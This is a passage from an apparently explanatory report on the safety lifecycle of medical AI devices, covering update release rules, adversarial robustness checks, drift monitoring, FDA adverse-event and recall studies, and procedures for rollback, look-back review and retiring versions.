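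It also shows problems with the rules. The candidate in round 8 was 0.026 below the fixed reference of 0.723, which is over the tolerance of 0.015, so it should have gone to clinical review. The round 7 candidate did go to review, even though its sensitivity was slightly better. The paper says the round 8 candidate passed every check and doesn't explain the difference.

The drift limits also have a gap. A drift score of 0.412 led to conditional approval, but a score of 1.000 left the candidate with full approval because it was above the range for minor drift. A score of 0.80 would trigger neither conditional approval nor the drift alarm.

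The sensitivity tolerance is probably too fine for the amount of data. Afdideh and colleagues compare results directly with the limits, without confidence intervals, because 4,067 patients is a large test set. But sensitivity depends only on the patients with sepsis. If 8.8% of patients in the Golden dataset had sepsis, as in the first training set, that is about 360 patients, and a difference of 0.015 in sensitivity is about five of them. The researchers recommend confidence intervals for real use with small samples, and confidence intervals could have helped in this test too.

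The rejected model's AUC was still 0.912, compared with 0.922 in round 0. The model ranked patients almost as well as before but missed most of those with sepsis at its cutoff. The software sets the cutoff from the training data, so the false labels had probably moved it. A manufacturer that checked only AUC might have released this version.

Rejecting the candidate also left the bad records in the training data. In this simulation, every batch was added to the training pool whatever the decision, so the 25,000 corrupted records made up about half of the pool by the end. A manufacturer using these rules would need to quarantine a suspect batch before training on it.

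### The brain-tumour test

The second test used MRI scans and a network that outlines the core of a brain tumour. Afdideh and colleagues measured how well its outlines overlapped with those approved by experts, on a scale from 0 to 1. They set the floor at 0.676, 0.05 below a reference model's score. They used only approval, rejection and the alarm, arguing that a model for planning treatment is either good enough or not.

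The Golden dataset contained post-treatment scans from 200 patients. The first two candidates scored 0.646 and 0.673, and both were rejected under the rules. The next five were approved, and the last of them scored 0.742.

The researchers had by then begun adding scans taken before surgery. Overlap on the new batches rose as high as 0.931, which alone would have suggested that the model was improving, but overlap on the Golden dataset fell to between 0.698 and 0.723. The rules rejected all five remaining candidates because they were worse than the approved version, although each scored above the minimum.

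However, the requirement never to fall below the approved version is strict. If one version gets a high score partly by luck, later versions of equal quality will fail. A small tolerance would reduce this problem, as long as the fixed reference stayed in place to prevent a slow decline.

### Robustness as a condition for release

Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS doesn't yet deal with deliberate attacks. But the general form of its rejection rule allows any safety measure to have its own floor, so a manufacturer could add robust accuracy without changing the structure. An invented update shows the effect:

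| Measure | Current version | Update | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.91 | 0.93 | No lower than the current version | Pass |
| Robust accuracy | 0.62 | 0.41 | At least 0.55 | Fail |

Because of the second row, the manufacturer has to reject an update it would otherwise release, then try again, perhaps with adversarial training.

Whether this is the right result depends on how common attacks are, as with adversarial training. At a hospital with 1,000 pneumothoraces and 10 altered images among 100,000 X-rays, the update would find about 20 more pneumothoraces and give about 2 more wrong answers on altered images, so rejecting it would probably harm patients. For an insurer with 100 altered photographs among 1,000, the update would give about 21 more wrong answers on the altered photographs, which could easily outweigh the gain in sensitivity.

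Where attacks are likely, it therefore makes sense to reject any update whose robustness falls below a fixed minimum. In an ordinary hospital, a large fall in robustness should instead lead to clinical review, where reviewers can weigh it against the update's benefits.

Average robust accuracy can hide newly wrong cases just as ordinary accuracy does. Angioni and colleagues found that image classifiers with higher robust accuracy than their predecessors still failed under attack on some images where the older models had held up. They count these "robustness negative flips" as the share of test images that meet both conditions:

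- the old version is right under an attack made against the old version
- the new version is wrong under an attack made against the new version.

To reduce the number, they add a penalty to adversarial training that keeps the new version close to the old one on altered images the old one classified correctly. They report that this worked better than the alternatives they tried, but did not test it on diagnostic models.

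### Does retraining make a model less robust?

Ordinary retraining rewards a model for using the faint patterns that adversarial training taught it to ignore, so some loss of protection is likely.

The available experiments support this, though they used everyday images. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on small photographs. The researchers pruned it (removed parts of the network to make it smaller) and then fine-tuned it. Robustness fell much faster than ordinary accuracy, even when the fine-tuning was also adversarial. The loss might be smaller in an update that doesn't change the network's size.

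Even continuing the original training can make a model less robust to attacks. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compared a model at its most robust point with the same model after further training. The later version no longer withstood attacks on a substantial share of test images, but it still classified those images correctly without an attack, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the change.

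John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, attacked three fine-tuned networks and found that which one was most robust depended on the images and the attack. They didn't measure robustness before fine-tuning, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning reduced it.

This evidence is enough to justify repeating the attack test after every retraining, because a model may lose robustness without losing ordinary accuracy. It does not show how much robustness a chest X-ray model would lose in a typical update.

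### When an attack test stops being reliable

Reusing saved altered images is the easiest way to repeat an attack test on each new version, but the results quickly become misleading because the attacker tailored those images to the old version's weights.

Suppose retraining flips the signs of half the weights in the earlier linear model, but leaves their sizes and the X-ray's score of 0.82 unchanged. The effects of the pixel changes saved from attacking the old version then cancel out, so the new version appears immune, but an attack calculated on its own weights would still lower the score to 0.39. The tester should keep the original images and attack settings, but recalculate the changes for every version.

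Developers can also overfit to a test, adapting their models to it so closely that a good result no longer shows how the models would perform elsewhere. This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose a developer trains 20 candidates that all have a true robust accuracy of 0.53, and tests each on 200 images. If chance affects each result independently, the best will typically score about 0.60 and pass the 0.55 floor, although its true accuracy is below it. Fixed sets of ordinary cases, including a Golden dataset that a manufacturer uses year after year, have the same weakness.

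The manufacturer can reserve a second set of images for testing only the final candidate, and record how many candidates it tried. The testers should also include at least one attack that the developers didn't use in training.

When the manufacturer adds a stronger attack to the test, it should run that attack on the current version as well as the update. For example, the current version might score 0.62 under the old attack but 0.50 under the new one. An update that scores 0.53 under the new attack is below the minimum score, but rejecting it would leave hospitals with the current version, which is less robust.

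## Monitoring, rollback and withdrawal of deployed versions

A model that passes every test before release can still fail in use. Manufacturers generally lock AI devices after authorisation, as Afdideh and colleagues note, so the weights stay the same until someone installs an update. When results get worse between updates, the usual causes are changes in the patients, scanners or surrounding software, but tampering is also possible.

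Staff often can't check the model's answers against the true diagnosis. A CT scan may confirm a pneumothorax the same afternoon, but many patients never have a CT. Confirming breast screening results takes far longer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's mammography AI, used a 39-month follow-up, long enough to include cancers that appeared between screening rounds. In the meantime, a hospital has to rely on indirect signals.

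| Signal | Example | When it arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Image brightness, patients' ages, scanner model | Within minutes | Many changes do no harm |
| Outputs | Share of X-rays flagged | Within a day | More disease and more false alarms look the same |
| Clinician disagreement | A radiologist reports a pneumothorax that the software missed | When the radiologist signs the report | Radiologists may follow the software |
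| Outcomes | A later CT scan, biopsy or return visit | After days or years | Only some patients have the test |

The faster signals can reveal when a threshold needs recalibrating. The mammography study ran the AI on 9,266 cases at 12 sites, without affecting anyone's care, and found a shift in the data that made recalibration necessary.

Hospitals need to monitor several signals because one can change while another doesn't. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested drift detectors on chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 appeared, and found that a model's performance alone was a poor guide to whether its inputs had changed. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* discusses what to do when images look different but performance seems unaffected. In that case, checking a sample of the new images is usually a better first step than retraining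 the model straight away.

In Europe, manufacturers have to monitor their medical devices after sale. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* describes how a manufacturer could meet this duty by regularly comparing live inputs with its clinical validation data. The manufacturer would need access to the live inputs, which are patient data held by hospitals.

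### A number for drift

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of the drift measures in Afdideh and colleagues' monitoring system, compares two sets of shares:

D = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of X-rays in group i during a reference period, and qᵢ is the share now. D is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the shares move apart. This invented example groups X-rays by the model's score:

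| Score | Share in March (p) | Share in June (q) | q ln(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 80% | 70% | −0.0935 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 15% | 20% | 0.0575 |
| Above 0.5 | 5% | 10% | 0.0693 |

The last column adds up to a D of about 0.033. If the June shares come from one day's 240 X-rays, D would be below about 0.012 on 95% of days from chance alone, so 0.033 deserves attention. With only 50 X-rays, the limit is about 0.060, and the same change could easily be chance. In the COVID-19 experiments, detection also depended heavily on sample size.

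A 95% limit produces about 18 false alarms a year for each signal checked daily. A hospital can reduce them by setting a higher limit or waiting for two unusual days in a row, but it will then take longer to notice real changes.

D also can't show whether the change matters. The model flagged twice as many X-rays in June as in March, which could mean more false alarms or more patients with collapsed lungs.

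### The record upgrade at NYU Langone

Monitoring inputs doesn't require diagnoses, so it could catch the changes that the record upgrade caused at NYU Langone. Harish and colleagues flagged these changes immediately but don't name the affected fields.

If an upgrade changed the unit for blood glucose from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre, a value of 100 would become about 5.6. This kind of fault stands out because almost every patient's number would fall by the same factor overnight.

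The team was right to correct the mapping between the record and the model's inputs. Rolling back to an older version would have left the inputs wrong, and retraining would have fitted the model to the error. The brief account shows that monitoring can catch this kind of fault, but not how reliably, because it omits how many patients were affected and how many false alarms the system normally raises.

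### Drift, software fault or attack?

Once a signal changes, investigators can narrow down the cause with a few checks. The benchmark exams are the stored studies with known scores.

| Check | Drift | Software fault | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the change start? | Slowly, or with a new scanner, treatment or season | Usually just after an installation or a change of settings | At any time |
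| Which studies does it affect? | One patient group or scanner, or all of them | Many studies on one server or version | Perhaps a few, from one clinic or account |
| Do benchmark exams get their recorded scores? | Yes | Usually not | Yes if someone altered images, often not if someone altered the model |
| Do files match the hashes from capture? | Yes | Usually | Not if someone altered them after capture |

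Replacing a 1.5-tesla MRI machine with a 3-tesla one can lower a model's performance, according to *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology*. The model's scores on the benchmark exams would not change, because neither the model nor the exams had changed, and the errors would cluster in scans from the new machine.

Staff should send the benchmark exams along the same route as ordinary scans. Exams loaded directly into the model would bypass the routing rules and input mapping, so the test would miss faults in either.

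These checks can't establish intent. A cutoff that moved from 0.50 to 0.70 has the same effect whether an engineer mistyped it or an intruder chose it. Investigators have to find out whose account was used to make the change, then ask that person about it.

A few altered images would not show up in overall statistics. Suppose a model flags 5% of 100,000 X-rays a year, or 5,000. Chance typically moves that total up or down by about 70. An attacker who hides 10 pneumothoraces lowers it to 4,990, which nobody would notice. The attacker would have to hide about 140 to make the year's total clearly unusual.

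Counting flagged X-rays separately for each source can help. If all 10 altered X-rays came from a clinic that sent 500, the model would flag about 15 of that clinic's X-rays instead of the expected 25, a difference of two standard deviations. But the hospital would notice this only if it were monitoring that clinic's total. To catch isolated alterations, it still needs file hashes and detectors that check each image.

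### What adverse event reports miss

US manufacturers must report to the FDA any deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, and any malfunctions likely to cause either if they recurred. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023 in a dataset of 823 AI devices. It found that a gradual decline in a device's performance isn't a reportable event, even if it affects many patients.

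They illustrate the problem with a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device hasn't necessarily malfunctioned, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of no disease. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, something is clearly wrong, and no single patient's report would reveal it.

The reports also contain little information about most AI devices. A system for identifying microbes accounts for 319 reports and a blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. Babic and colleagues say that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of reports, but this is hard to reconcile with their table, in which the four most-reported product categories account for 82%.

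The date of the event is missing from 32% of reports, which makes it harder to work out which model version was running, and the location is missing from all of them. Some reports also identify the wrong cause. In one case, a heart analysis was negative, but the patient later had serious chest pain and a CT scan showed the result was wrong. The company reported an injury, then traced the error to one of its analysts rather than the software.

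Other problems never become reports. Babic and colleagues point out that doctors who find a triage tool unhelpful may simply ignore it.

One proposal is for manufacturers to report every three months on major changes to a device's training data and to the conditions in which hospitals use it. Manufacturers would also check that similar patients get similar results, partly by trying adversarial attacks on their own products. Quarterly reports would suit slow drift, but a faulty update needs a response within days.

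### Why manufacturers recall AI devices

Recalls provide more complete information about serious faults. A recall can mean correcting a product or removing it, so a hospital may keep using recalled software once the manufacturer has fixed it.

Manufacturers have recalled roughly one AI device in 20. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts 43 recalled devices out of 903 up to August 2024, with a median of 458 days between authorisation and recall. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) counts 60 out of 950 by November 2024. Of the 182 recalls in the second study, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route.

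*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) attributes 85 of 113 recalls to software, the most common cause. Its examples include flipped images and a program that could open another patient's scan during a comparison. These faults can cause a wrong diagnosis even if the model works correctly.

Studies that classify recalls differently emphasise other problems. Lee and colleagues put 109 of their 182 recalls under diagnostic or measurement errors, a category that describes the result more than the cause. In Ren and colleagues' study, the most frequently reported problems with recalled devices concerned how people used them.

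Few recalls are attributed to updates. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, analysed 162 recalls and found 68 attributed to software design but only 7 to software changes or change control. Yet *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of authorised radiology AI devices had received a new software version. The number of faulty updates is probably higher than 7, because manufacturers may fix one with another update without calling it a recall. Lee and colleagues left such updates out of their count.

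None of the four recall studies identifies an attack as a cause, but this is only modest evidence that attacks are rare. Lin and colleagues give one example recall for each of their 40 recalled devices, and none of the examples describes an attack. However, one of those devices had 27 recalls, so the examples leave out many recalls. Chen and colleagues' list of causes has no category for attacks, and manufacturers were still investigating 37 of the 162 recalls.

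*Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* lists 18 security warnings that the FDA issued between June 2013 and January 2025, with no reported injuries or deaths. The warnings cover weaknesses in medical devices and hospital systems generally, and a weakness isn't proof that anyone exploited it.

### How to roll back a version

Suppose a hospital updates its chest X-ray software from version 4.9 to 5.0. The new version misreads a header field in some files from one portable scanner, so the model receives those images inverted. This changes only three or four labels a day, too few to stand out in the daily totals. After 18 days, a radiologist notices several strange results from the same machine.

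1. The administrator on call stops sending X-rays to version 5.0 and hides any results that doctors haven't yet seen. Radiologists go back to the ordinary reading order.
2. Before anyone reinstalls or restarts the server, staff copy the weights, settings, container image and logs, and record their hashes. They store the copies where the server's usual administrators can't change them.
3. The hospital chooses between version 4.9 and reading without AI. Reading without AI is the safer choice until staff know the cause, because an older version may have the same fault.
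4. If they choose 4.9, staff check its hash against the registry and run the benchmark exams. They also run it in silent mode on recent X-rays from every scanner now in use.
5. The hospital tells radiologists and emergency doctors what is running, since when, and which earlier results they should doubt. It also tells the manufacturer, which has to decide whether the fault is reportable.

Someone has to decide in advance what justifies the first step. Afdideh and colleagues point out that neither US nor European rules specify which measurements should trigger a rollback, and the limits they give for their own alarm are only illustrative. For instance, a hospital could stop the software if a benchmark score changes without explanation or if a radiologist confirms two similar misses in a week.

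Restoring version 4.9 may bring back a software library with a security hole that 5.0 had closed. Updating the library would create a new version that needs tests, so a quicker option is to restrict the server's network connections until a corrected release arrives. The hospital may also have bought a scanner since it last used 4.9. If nobody has tested 4.9 on that scanner's images, those X-rays should go to ordinary reading. Staff must also restore the old cutoff, because one chosen for 5.0 may be wrong for 4.9.

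Switching off the AI is easy only if enough people are available to do the work without it. In a simulation in the mammography study, replacing the second human reader with the AI reduced reading time by 32%. A screening service that cut its staff to match would struggle to bring back second readers at short notice.

Software that takes actions is harder to reverse. Restoring the old version of a program that sends referrals doesn't cancel those already sent. In the design by Wu and colleagues, each approved action therefore has its own rollback plan. The system also stores a hash of the information available before each action, so investigators can judge the decision by that information.

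### Finding the patients who may need help

Rolling back protects future patients. The hospital also has to find those whose X-rays version 5.0 misread, which is called a look-back review.

Staff first search the logs for the hash of version 5.0. This is more reliable than searching by installation date, because servers may have switched at different times. The faulty version ran for 18 days on 240 studies a day, so the search finds 4,320 studies. Staff rerun them all on a version that reads the header correctly. At ten seconds each, this takes 12 hours.

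The two versions disagree on 1.5% of the studies, or about 65, and a radiologist reviews these without seeing either version's answer. At five minutes each, the review takes about five and a half hours. Rereading all 4,320 studies at two minutes each would take 144 hours. The results might look like this:

| Stage | Studies |
|---|---|
| Read by version 5.0 | 4,320 |
| Label changed in the rerun | 65 |
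| Changed from negative to positive | 48 |
| Pneumothorax confirmed by the reviewer | 9 |
| Pneumothorax also missing from the original report | 2 |

The radiologist should start with the 48 studies that changed from negative to positive, because those patients may have an untreated pneumothorax. In seven of the nine confirmed cases, the original radiologist had found the pneumothorax even though the software missed it. The hospital needs to contact the other two patients' doctors at once. It should also check whether the software's mistake delayed treatment for any of the seven.

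The rerun can't find a pneumothorax that both versions missed. To estimate how many remain, the radiologist could read a random 300 of the 4,255 studies on which the versions agreed. Finding no errors would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, so the 4,255 studies could still contain up to about 43 errors.

If the hospital suspects an attack, staff must check the archived images against their original hashes before the rerun. Otherwise, both versions may process the same altered image and produce the same wrong answer.

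Faster detection reduces the number of studies to rerun and review. If the hospital had noticed the fault after three days, it would have had to rerun 720 studies and review about 11.

### Retiring a version

Manufacturers eventually stop supporting even versions that work well. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from IMDRF, the international forum of national regulators, describes considerations for managing AI devices throughout their life. It is intended for manufacturers and doesn't set common rules for every country, so a hospital should put its own needs in the contract.

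Before a version is withdrawn, the hospital needs to know the last date for security fixes and the name of the replacement, with enough notice to test it in silent mode. A year's notice would be reasonable for software that doctors use every day. Doctors also need to know whether the new version will look different or handle certain patients differently.

On the final day, staff should remove the old version's routing rules, user accounts and network certificates. Otherwise, a forgotten server could keep receiving patients' scans or give an intruder a way in. Staff should move the model files and records into secure storage so that they can rerun the old version on an isolated computer if necessary.

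Some hospitals will miss the deadline, perhaps because the replacement doesn't work with an old archive. The unsupported version may give the same answers as before, but nobody is fixing its security holes or testing it on new scanners. Recalls can take years to resolve. When Lee and colleagues finished their study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. The study doesn't show how many hospitals were still using the faulty products.

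Manufacturers can find old versions still in use by asking each hospital for the version hash from a recent result. A hospital can search its own logs for versions past their support date. If it can't replace one immediately, it should restrict the server's connections, limit the software to scanners it has been tested on, and set a date for switching it off.
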